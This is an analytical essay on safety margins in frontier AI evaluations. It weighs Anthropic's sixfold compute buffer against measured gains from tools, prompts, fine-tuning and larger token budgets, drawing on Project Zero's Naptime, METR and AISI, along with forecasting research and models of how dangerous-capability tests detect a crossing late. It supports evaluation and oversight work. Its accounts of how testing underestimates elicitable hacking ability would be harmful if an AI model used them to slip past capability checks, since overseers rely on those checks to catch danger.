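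| Reasoning step by step | About 9 on maths problems | 1.2 to 2 on seven tests with other models |
| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and ratings | More than 3,900 at following instructions | None on many language tests |

Davidson and colleagues gave several reasons to distrust the larger figures. Researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose tests on which it does well. Some of the large plain models had been trained on too little data for their size, which weakened them and made the enhanced models look better by comparison. This problem affected the first estimate for step-by-step reasoning. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated it using models that probably didn't have the problem, they got the much lower figures in the table, though the tests also involved less maths. They had also generally kept the highest gain they found on each benchmark, so their survey is a better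 guide to a technique's potential than to its usual effect.

In the worst case, Anthropic's original design left a factor of 1.5 for everything except growth between tests. Nearly all the headline gains exceed this factor, and most exceed the full sixfold buffer. Even the lower estimates for step-by-step reasoning have a median of 1.4, which would use up almost all of the 1.5.

This comparison is too harsh on Anthropic, however. The company had promised to test its models with close to the best techniques it knew, so the margin had to cover only what later techniques would add. The better-trained verifier is the right kind of example because its gain of 8 is measured against a verifier from a paper published two years earlier. At a steady rate, that improvement would have been a factor of about 1.3 every three months, Anthropic's testing interval, and a margin of 1.5 would just have covered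 it.

New techniques don't arrive at a steady rate, though, and someone who finds a better verifier gains the whole factor of 8 at once. A thief who keeps a stolen model for two years would also gain all of it, which is enough to use up even a sixfold margin. Fine-tuning the new verifier took only about 0.001% of the compute used for the original training, although people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps by hand.

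A developer could set its margin more sensibly if it knew how fast gains from post-training enhancements accumulate. Eli and Joel tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, partly to help with risk assessments. They published the draft as background for planned experiments and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork.

### When a gain has no value

Some enhancements let a model do things that no plain model could do at any size. Davidson and colleagues describe researchers who connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, which it used to carry out chemical experiments. A plain language model only produces text, so training it with a hundred times the compute might improve its instructions for the experiment but still wouldn't let it operate the equipment. Since no amount of training compute would let the plain model match the enhanced one, the enhancement's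 effect can't be expressed as a multiple of training compute.

Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many kinds of agent software. They suggested comparing two agents instead of comparing an agent with a plain model. A developer could then measure how much better new agent software is than the software the developer used in its own tests. But few researchers had published the data for such comparisons.

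A matching plain model might also be possible to build but not exist yet. A developer testing its largest model always faces this problem, because it has no larger model to compare it with. It can measure the gain on smaller models and assume the figure holds at full size, but larger models often benefit more from enhancements. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues did not extend their estimates to larger models.

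The measure also fails when extra training compute barely improves the score, because b in the formula is then close to zero. On one set of algebra problems, a plain model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion, and the formula gave step-by-step reasoning a gain of 0.05. That would mean the technique was as harmful as removing 95% of the training compute, but it raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. On a set of competition maths problems, the same kind of calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million for two techniques combined, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

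Scores near the top of a test cause a similar problem. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute, if errors are already rare and training follows a widely used scaling law. A technique that raised a score from 98% to 99% would therefore count as equivalent to about 90 times the training compute. That figure may be reasonable if the 2% of errors would have made an attack fail, but on many tests the improvement would hardly matter.

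### A large gain from better tools, and a smaller one

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, showed how much tools can matter. The original CyberSecEval 2 test gave a model a program's source code and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The model had to answer immediately, without explaining its reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought this was unrealistically difficult, since human researchers form a guess, try it and revise it. Their system, Naptime, let models reason at length, look through the code, run small programs, watch the target program as it ran and have their answers checked automatically.

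Project Zero described GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% on the buffer overflow tests as an improvement of up to 20 times. That figure is a ratio of scores, so it doesn't mean the tools were worth 20 times the training compute.

Smaller models gained less, and their results show what happens if someone tries to convert the improvement into compute. These are the scores with 20 attempts:

| Model | Original prompt | With Naptime |
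|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Suppose GPT-4 Turbo took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ratio Davidson and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Without tools, the extra compute would have added only 0.01 to the score. Tools added 0.02 to the smaller model's score, so the formula gives a gain of 100 for an improvement that could easily be due to chance. They added 0.80 to the larger model's score, for which the formula gives a gain of 10⁸⁰. Neither figure is meaningful, because the score without tools hardly depended on compute.

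The improvement also varied with the test and the prompt. On a second set of tests, about more advanced memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.42 to 0.76 with 20 attempts when both set-ups used the same crash detection method. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it on a single attempt, but much better over 20. Glazunov and Brand found that adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to look for a flaw and exploit it, raised the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to 0.72 on the buffer overflow tests. The sentence added no training compute and almost no inference compute.

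Project Zero cautioned that these isolated puzzles were far from real security research, where much of the difficulty is knowing where to look. But within five months, its next system had found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Willison, 2024) reports that SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached a release. The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models in the Naptime tests, so the team got practical value from an existing model by building better software around it.

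A study of GPT-4 points the other way. METR (2024) compared GPT-4 before fine-tuning with two later versions, and included GPT-3.5 Turbo for reference. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably had a different base, so any difference in performance might not have come from post-training. According to a machine-written summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, OpenAI's post-training raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If that step took ten times the compute, post-training had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10.

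METR then tried to improve the agents further with better prompts and tools. PulseAugur reports that the gains were smaller and not statistically significant, and that METR took this as a sign that it may be hard to make a model dramatically more dangerous once its developer has fine-tuned it well.

This result favors a small margin, but it's limited evidence. METR had trouble finding strong agent designs to compare with its own, because several needed repeated submissions with feedback, which its tasks didn't allow. One of these was Language Agent Tree Search, which Davidson and colleagues credited with a gain of more than 10 on a programming test. A result may also fail to reach statistical significance because the test was too small to detect a real improvement.

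The two results are compatible because the studies started from different baselines. Project Zero improved on the original CyberSecEval 2 test, which had not let the models reason or use tools, while METR tried to improve on agents that already could. A developer whose testing resembles that original test needs a very large margin, and one that tests more carefully can use a smaller one. Neither study gives a figure that another developer could copy, because the size of the gain depends on how good that developer's tests already are.

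### AISI's study of inference budgets

Larger inference budgets should be easier to convert into training compute than new tools are, because inference and training are both amounts of computation. Much of the evidence on whether a single conversion rate would work comes from AISI's June 2026 study. In the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran every model with the same simple agent software on five benchmarks.

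Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When an attempt grew too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, though the software stopped it if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Each model made five attempts at every task in which it learned whether its answers were correct and five in which it did not.

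The researchers compared scores at these budgets with scores at the budgets other evaluators typically use. The table's last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets, so that the benchmarks can be compared.

| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
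| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks tiny only because its typical budget was already close to the maximum. Per tenfold increase in budget, it is nearly as large as the gain on FrontierMath, though this estimate is rough because it comes from a narrow range of budgets. In its own summary, AISI measures from 1 million tokens instead of the typical budgets, and reports an improvement of about 25% on the software tasks when the budget rises to 10 million.

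The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain. The spread is almost as large as the gain, which suggests that some models benefited far more than others. The two oldest models did stop improving earlier than the newer ones. The researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so reliably solving one more would raise a model's score by 8.3 points. Newer models may also have seen some of the public problems in training.

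For cybersecurity, the researchers used results that AISI had already collected under similar rules. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, had attempted 71 short hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens each. The researchers counted a model as still improving at the token limit if its score rose between half the limit and the full limit at a rate of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

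All ten models were still improving. About 8% of the exercises needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had stopped improving at a low level, and Mythos Preview, the newest, had stopped at a high level.

### One exchange rate or one for each task

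To convert tokens into training compute, a developer needs to know how much each of them improves the score. If a tenfold increase in tokens adds a points, and a tenfold increase in training compute adds b, then

training compute equivalent to ten times the tokens = 10^(a ÷ b)

McFadyen and colleagues measured a but not b, since they didn't vary training compute. Suppose b is 10 points on every benchmark. Ten times the tokens would then be equivalent to about 15 times the training compute on FrontierMath, 4 times on Humanity's Last Exam and 1.03 times on HealthBench. A developer that used the FrontierMath rate for everything would hold a needlessly large margin for medical advice, while one that used the HealthBench rate would leave out almost all of the effect on mathematics. b also differs between benchmarks, but this would cancel the differences in a only if tasks benefited from training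 in the same proportion as they benefit from tokens.

The differences probably come from the tasks. AISI found that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when feedback is weak or missing. Longer tasks also need more tokens. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens therefore makes a large difference on tasks that take people a few hours and almost none on tasks that take them a minute.

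A separate rate for each task avoids this problem. A developer could run the same hacking exercises on several checkpoints from one training run, each with several token budgets, and measure both a and b. It could then report what multiple of training compute would give the same improvement as going from 5 million to 50 million tokens, for this family of models and these exercises. AISI's results don't rule this out, and it would be much better than using a rate measured on another task.

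The rate would still hold only for a limited range of budgets. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, so any rate measured below that point would be wrong above it. On the hacking exercises, nobody knows where the improvement stops, so a rate measured up to 50 million tokens gives little guidance about an attacker who uses a billion. The developer would also have to remeasure the rate for each new generation of models, because newer models usually make better use of large budgets.

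The effect of extra tokens also depends on how someone uses them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On HealthBench, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%, although making a single attempt longer had made almost no difference. On FrontierMath, where longer attempts had helped a lot, splitting the tokens raised the average only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did slightly worse. Extra tokens on HealthBench therefore add almost nothing if a model works on one answer for longer, but they help substantially if it writes ten answers and someone can recognise the best one.

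A developer could handle this by using the tokens in whichever way scores highest, since an attacker can do the same. The developer would then have a table of rates, with an entry for each combination of dangerous task, budget range and model generation. Such a table might be accurate, but it is far from the single common unit that made compute attractive. No general formula can replace the table yet. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how performance changes when training and inference compute grow together, because researchers have not yet worked out a scaling law that covers both.

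### How long a sixfold margin lasts

Even if a developer could price every technique, the unit it uses is uncertain. If better training methods multiply effective compute by g each year, they alone use up a sixfold margin in

months = 12 × ln 6 ÷ ln g

To illustrate how fast AI research might speed up, Anthropic's 2026 policy assumes that efficiency triples in a normal year. The higher rates in the table are hypothetical and show how much the answer depends on the assumed growth in efficiency. The last column adds fourfold yearly growth in training compute, the rate Heim and Koessler estimate.

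| Yearly growth in efficiency | Margin lasts, from efficiency alone | Margin lasts if training compute also grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 20 months | 9 months |
| 6x | 12 months | 7 months |
| 16x | 8 months | 5 months |
| 60x | 5 months | 4 months |

The highest rate is 20 times the lowest, but the margin's lifetime varies only by a factor of about four, or about two when training compute grows as well. A developer can therefore usefully say that its margin will last "between four and nine months", even if it has little idea how fast efficiency is improving. The range is still wide enough to affect its testing schedule. If it tests every six months, the margin lasts until the next test at the two lower rates but runs out sooner at the two higher ones. These lifetimes apply only to new models, because better training methods don't improve a model that someone has already trained or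 stolen.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as efficiency. A researcher can measure how much less compute a new method needs to predict text equally well, or to reach the same score on a set of tasks. Text prediction leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as training a model to reason for longer. Task scores may include them, depending on which versions of the models the researcher tests. A developer could therefore count the same improvement twice if it takes its rate of efficiency improvement from task scores and then adds a separate allowance for post-training enhancements. If it uses text prediction without that allowance, it misses the improvement.

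The answer also depends on the size of the models. Fogelson and colleagues report a finding by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on both papers, that much of the progress in training methods has a larger effect at larger scales. A simple scaling law shows why. Leaving aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, loss falls with training compute C as

loss = A × C^(−α)

where A and α are constants. Some improvements act like a fixed multiplier on C, so a method that is twice as efficient in a small experiment is also twice as efficient in a large training run. Others increase α. If a new method makes α 10% larger and leaves A unchanged, a model trained with C units of compute matches an older one trained with C^1.1 units, and the method is worth a factor of C^0.1.

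C is 1 at the size where the two methods do equally well. The new method is equivalent to 2 times as much compute when C is a thousand, 4 times when C is a million, and 8 times when C is a billion. A developer that measured the method when C was a thousand would think it had used up a factor of 2 out of its sixfold margin. When C is a billion, the method's factor of 8 would exceed the whole margin.

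Fogelson and colleagues use a single growth rate for efficiency in their model and say that this kind of progress would not change their conclusions about whether small developers catch up with large ones in the long run. A safety margin covers a much shorter period, where a factor of 2 and a factor of 8 lead to very different decisions.

The uncertainty also affects estimates of how much extra inference compute is worth. On AISI's hacking exercises, using 20 times as many tokens lengthened the time horizon of the most capable models about sevenfold. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, that equals about 13 months of progress.

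Suppose that all of this progress came from growth in effective compute. If efficiency grows threefold a year and training compute fourfold, effective compute grows about 15-fold in 13 months. If efficiency grows 60-fold a year instead, it grows about 400-fold. Both figures are well above six, so the developer can tell that a sixfold margin would not cover an attacker with 20 times its token budget. To decide how much larger the margin should be, the developer would need to know which figure is more accurate.

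## Whether rough numbers lead to better decisions than unstated judgment

A poorly measured margin could still be worth publishing if people make better decisions with it than without it. The closest evidence comes from intelligence and foreign policy, where officials have argued for decades over whether to put numbers on their judgments.

### What vague words leave out

Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of working, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The person who wrote that phrase expected readers to take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

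Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tell this story and then measure how much accuracy vague language costs. They used the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world events between 2011 and 2015. Each forecast received a score for error:

score = (outcome − forecast)²

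The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

The researchers then rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a verbal category would cover. With three levels of confidence, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%. The table gives the average increase in error. Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year.

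| Scale after rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Official US intelligence scale of seven terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three ranges (low, medium and high confidence) | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two ranges (likely or unlikely) | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' figures are so large partly because their errors were already tiny and a few questions raise the average. Their median loss with two ranges was 142%.

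These results favour numbers over a phrase such as "sufficiently below the threshold", which only sorts models into two groups. But they give little reason to prefer an exact figure such as "six times" to a rougher scale with clear definitions. Most forecasters lost less than 1% of their accuracy when the researchers replaced exact percentages with the seven official terms. A developer that defined "narrow" as a margin of two to four times and "moderate" as four to eight times might also lose very little accuracy.

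In the study, the researchers rounded numbers that people had already given, so they measured how much information the numbers held. But they didn't test whether the same people would have judged better or worse if they had thought in words from the start.

### Overconfidence with and without numbers

Intelligence agencies often defend vague wording by arguing that a number makes a guess look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Contrary to what critics of numbers had predicted, participants who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support a risky action than those who read verbal ones, and more willing to gather further information first.

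Participants who had to estimate the probabilities themselves did worse when they used numbers. Most people were already overconfident, and giving a number made them more so, especially the least accurate.

At an AI company, the test team estimates the margin and executives read it. If the findings carry over, asking for a number would make the executives more careful but could make the estimate less reliable. The company could reduce this problem by relying on the staff who have forecast best in the past. The effect on executives may be weaker than the findings suggest, because the participants had no money or career at stake in the choice. By contrast, the Anthropic employee who in 2024 cited the 6x buffer as a reason to continue regardless of the forecasts worked for a company with a great deal at stake.

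A later and larger study suggests that using words instead of numbers wouldn't reduce the overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. Nearly all the participants (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgment. The bias was similar whether they answered in numbers or in words, so an official who writes "very likely" is probably about as overconfident as one who writes "90%", but the error is harder to see.

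The officials were also especially prone to false positives, accepting statements that turned out to be untrue. If a developer asks its staff only whether a model is safely below the threshold, they may therefore agree too readily. The developer could ask other staff whether the model has already crossed the threshold, and check whether the two answers are compatible.

Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. But Friedman measured quick intuitions in a survey, whereas a company's safety report takes weeks and involves several people. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made in the course of their work found that they were underconfident. A slow process with several reviewers may therefore produce a different bias, and an AI company can find out which one it has only by comparing its forecasts with what happens.

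A developer that sets a safety margin shifts its best estimate in the cautious direction because an error the other way would do more harm. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* measured how far people make this kind of adjustment when overestimating and underestimating have different consequences. People adjusted less than they should have, given how much they knew. If test teams do the same, their margins will tend to be too small, whether they state them in numbers or in words.

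A published number may also influence later ones. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that an arbitrary number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of an unrelated quantity, an effect called anchoring. Anchoring may explain why Anthropic's buffer, Google's testing interval and Naver's retesting rule all used a factor of six, although the three measure different things. Alternatively, the companies may have copied a figure that looked like an accepted standard.

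### When rough categories are multiplied

Some methods look like calculations but are as imprecise as words. A risk matrix, for example, sorts dangers by likelihood and severity, usually into a few levels of each, and gives every combination a rating. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that such a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

Suppose a risk matrix counts a likelihood of 50% or more as high and 50 or more deaths as severe. A danger with a 45% chance of killing 45 people falls below both thresholds, so it gets the lowest rating. A danger with a 51% chance of killing 10 people gets a higher rating because its likelihood is high. Yet the expected number of deaths is about 20 in the first case and 5 in the second. Cox found that such errors are worst when the more likely harms are less severe. Many AI risks probably follow this pattern, since a minor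 cyberattack is much more likely than an engineered pandemic.

Forecasters could use seven categories with little loss because each forecast was a single quantity, whereas a safety margin is the product of three allowances. If a developer calls each allowance "small", and small means a factor between 1 and 2, the total could be anything from 1 to 8. The developer can use categories for the final margin, but it needs numbers to work out which one.

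### From many forecasts to one threshold

The tournament's organisers had hundreds of thousands of forecasts and could score each one within months, but a model crosses a danger threshold for the first time only once. Some philosophers and economists have doubted that a probability means anything for a unique event. Others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it is depends on which events one compares it with (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). The tournament supports this reply, because people could forecast particular elections and nuclear tests with some skill, even though each happens only once.

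The harder problem is that developers get very little feedback on the margins they set. Someone who is 90% confident and turns out to be wrong may just have been unlucky. If they make ten independent forecasts and their 90% confidence is justified, the chance that six or fewer come true is only about 1.3%. If they are right only 58% of the time, as Friedman's officials were, six or fewer would be the usual result. Ten forecasts are therefore often enough to reveal overconfidence that large, but a developer with one margin and one threshold has no series of results to average.

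The time scale is also different. The tournament's average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a sixfold margin takes more than 15 months to use up, about six times as long. The tournament can't show how well people forecast that far ahead, because its organisers asked only questions they could settle while it was running.

A developer could get some of this feedback by breaking the margin into smaller forecasts. Before training its next model, it might estimate a 90% chance that the model will score below 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and a 70% chance that better tools will add less than ten points within six months. After checking a few rounds of forecasts against results, it would know how far to trust its figures. Anthropic may already have some forecasts to check, because its 2023 policy required an internal forecast of a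 model's abilities before every training run, including the likelihood of reaching the next safety level. These forecasts weren't binding, and Anthropic didn't promise in the policy to publish them.

Such forecasts need outcomes that people can agree on, so the tournament's questions had to be precise enough for a judge to record what happened. Anthropic's estimates for Claude 3 Opus might not have been that precise, since the contributors may have forecast different events. A good record of forecasting ordinary test scores would also be weaker evidence that a team can forecast an ability that appears suddenly. But a team that can't forecast next year's scores on hacking exercises probably can't forecast when a model will complete an entire attack either.

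### Margins in toxicology and engineering

Other fields have relied on rough margins for decades. To set a safe daily intake of a chemical, toxicologists traditionally take the highest dose that causes no observed harm in test animals and divide it by 100. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

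The two factors of ten are round numbers set by convention, and toxicologists multiply them much as a developer would multiply its allowances. This practice shows that a safety margin can be useful without being precise.

Toxicologists can raise the dose until animals become ill, so they know roughly where harm begins in at least one species. A developer that sets a sixfold margin has no such measurement to start from. Toxicologists can also compare animals with people for chemicals whose effects on both are known, and replace a default factor of 10 with a measured one. The nearest equivalent for AI is to calibrate on harmless abilities, which may not develop the same way as dangerous ones.

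A structure's safety factor is the load at which it would fail, divided by the highest load engineers expect it to carry. With a safety factor of 2, a beam meant for 10 tonnes has to hold 20. Engineers can load sample beams until they break. When a structure collapses in use, investigators can examine the wreckage, and the people who write building codes can require a larger factor.

Many engineers now prefer probabilistic design, in which they calculate the chance of failure from how much loads and materials vary. In 2011, the philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson compared this method with safety factors and concluded that engineers need both. Probabilities help show which of several improvements would reduce risk the most. But the calculation covers only the dangers that someone has quantified, while a safety factor gives some protection against the rest, such as a mistake in the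 theory or poor workmanship.

Safety factors in structural engineering are the best precedent for a compute-equivalent margin. If a safety factor is useful because nobody can calculate everything, a developer shouldn't have to derive its sixfold buffer from first principles. But a larger safety factor makes a beam stronger, so it can withstand overloads that nobody foresaw, whereas a larger compute margin only triggers a warning earlier and doesn't make the model any safer. That warning is useful only if the test can detect the danger and the company responds.

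Established industries can also link their margins to an amount of harm. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the highest yearly risk that various countries and industries tolerate for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The limits range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion, a millionfold difference, so mature fields don't agree on the right number either, but each limit refers to deaths. According to the paper, a pass mark of half a set of autonomy tasks is difficult to translate into a risk to society. A factor of six in training compute is at least as difficult to translate.

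Anderson-Samways and colleagues also show that putting a number on a phrase can reveal how much risk it allows. In 2023, Anthropic tentatively suggested that a model would reach the company's fourth safety level if AI became the primary source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons. They took this to mean that misuse of AI would add about as much risk as everything else combined. They cite research that puts the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around 1 in 100 a year. The proposed threshold would then be a hundred times the most permissive limit in the survey. The estimate of existing risk is very uncertain, and they warn that a company could choose whichever estimate suits it. Even so, few readers would have guessed from the words "primary source" that the threshold might be so high.

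AI testing has had failures to learn from, mostly small ones. Project Zero's Naptime system showed how much earlier testers had missed in GPT-4 Turbo, and METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same Claude model. Developers could collect such cases and choose a margin that would have covered, say, 95 out of 100 of them. The margin would then be based on experience, as margins in structural engineering are based on collapses and those in toxicology on animal tests. However, newer models gain more than older ones from the same increase in inference compute, whereas steel behaves much as it did twenty years ago, so a margin based on the models of 2024 could already be too small for those of 2026.

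Developers can't wait for the largest harms to happen before learning from them. They would have to learn from less severe incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and assume that these have the same causes as worse ones.

### How tests can report a crossing late

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, used a simple mathematical model to study how a developer could fail to notice that an AI system has crossed a threshold. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any of its tests has detected, so it can be too low but never too high. Let r be the rate at which the tests detect danger per unit of the scale. If r is constant, then

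chance of missing a crossing = e^(−r × distance past the threshold)

The system becomes more dangerous by one unit each period. The results below are for a system that eventually reaches 10 units. The detection rates of 2 and 0.5 are those that fit the published results.

| Tests | Chance of never noticing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 2 at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 periods |
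| Rate of 0.5 at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| Rate of 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Rate of 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 40% | 1.27 periods |
| Threshold set above the point where the rate falls | Over 80% | About 1 period |

The average delay can be misleading. When the weaker tests become sparse above level 6, the delay falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27, although the tests have become much worse. This happens because the average includes only the crossings that the developer notices, and the developer now misses 40% of all crossings. A company that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past crossings could therefore think the tests were improving.

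In the model, a fixed margin can also become too small as the system's level rises. If the detection rate is 0.5 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it, the estimate is too low by about 1.9 units on average when the system is at level 6, and by about 4.6 when it is at level 10. A margin of 2, chosen from the error measured at level 6, would cover the average error there but less than half of it at level 10. Bova and colleagues call this error "bias" and expect it to grow if developers have trouble building tests for more severe dangers.

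Moving all the testing effort to severe dangers doesn't solve the problem. If the tests are sparse up to level 6 and good only above it, the developer has little idea how dangerous its systems are until one is past the threshold. The researchers recommend dividing the effort between tests near the level of current systems and tests well above it.

They chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledge that detection rates will usually be hard to measure accurately. The model also assumes that danger lies on a single scale and that tests never give false alarms. So a developer can't use it to decide whether a margin should be 3 or 12. But it can show which assumption matters most, here how quickly the tests become sparser near the threshold, and a developer would struggle to find that out from a verbal judgment.

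A good test can also fail because the company dismisses its result. Bova and colleagues describe how a company working to a deadline might treat an early warning as a false alarm, then put its effort into justifying that decision, perhaps even by designing new tests.

### Whether the numbers held anyone back

Anthropic's first policy had a procedure for possible false alarms. If a model triggered a test before the next level of safeguards was ready, the company had to pause training and study the risk. It could resume without the safeguards if it decided the test had left a buffer of more than 6x and confirmed that the model was neither dangerous nor close to it. It then had to write new tests and change the policy, which required the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company.

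The pause and the board vote constrained the company because they would have taken time and left a public record. The 6x figure constrained it much less, because nobody could measure the buffer. Staff who wanted to continue could argue that it was 7x as easily as others could argue that it was 5x. The procedure would have worked almost as well if the policy had said "much too cautious" instead of "greater than 6x".

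Anthropic's record in the policy's first year fits this reading. It finished one set of evaluations three days late, which was an obvious breach because anyone could count the days. It also failed to build the sixfold buffer into its tests for one domain, a much larger shortfall that was harder to see. There is no sign that the buffer ever stopped a training run.

The current policy provides a second test, because it still explains its threshold for automated AI research in terms of "effective scaleup", a multiple that combines growth in compute with gains in efficiency. One way to reach the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in part because research has been automated. The earlier rate must be the fastest pace seen over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

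"Twice the rate" is less exact than it sounds because it doesn't specify a baseline. Suppose a normal year brings a ninefold scaleup, as in Anthropic's example, but progress without AI help would have slowed to threefold, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. A ninefold scaleup equals two successive threefold ones, so AI has doubled the pace relative to what would have happened without it, even though the pace is the same as in earlier years. Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 partly to settle this question, and decided that such a case would not count. It reasoned that the trend might continue unchanged if other causes of slowdown kept cancelling out the help from AI.

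That is a defensible choice, though it allows AI to do a great deal of the company's research without crossing this part of the threshold. The April revision had also changed how Anthropic applied the threshold. Defenders of numbers can point out that the figure made the ambiguity visible, since readers can work through a case like the one above and see which side of the threshold it falls on. They couldn't do that with a phrase such as "much faster progress". Critics can answer that the definition does little to constrain a company that rewrites it twice in four months while approaching the threshold.

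Anthropic intends the definition to match what it calls a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic develops such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay further development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. So the number can lead to a delay only in combination with a judgment about competitors, which the policy does not quantify.

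Outside checks could make it harder for a company to interpret its numbers in its own favour. In March 2024, Anderson-Samways and colleagues urged Anthropic to let outsiders verify its testing methods and individual results by the time it reached level 3. An outside reviewer could then have examined any decision to replace a test that a model had triggered. Anthropic's policy now provides for outside reviewers of some risk reports. They judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they can publish their disagreements as long as they don't disclose confidential details such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size".

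This restriction matters more for a compute-equivalent margin than for other kinds. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish how much compute they used for training, so outsiders can't calculate how much one model's effective compute exceeds another's. A reviewer could write that the company's margin is too small, but readers would have to trust the reviewer because they couldn't repeat the calculation. With a margin in test scores, an outsider could at least run a released model on a public test and compare the result with the developer's reported score.
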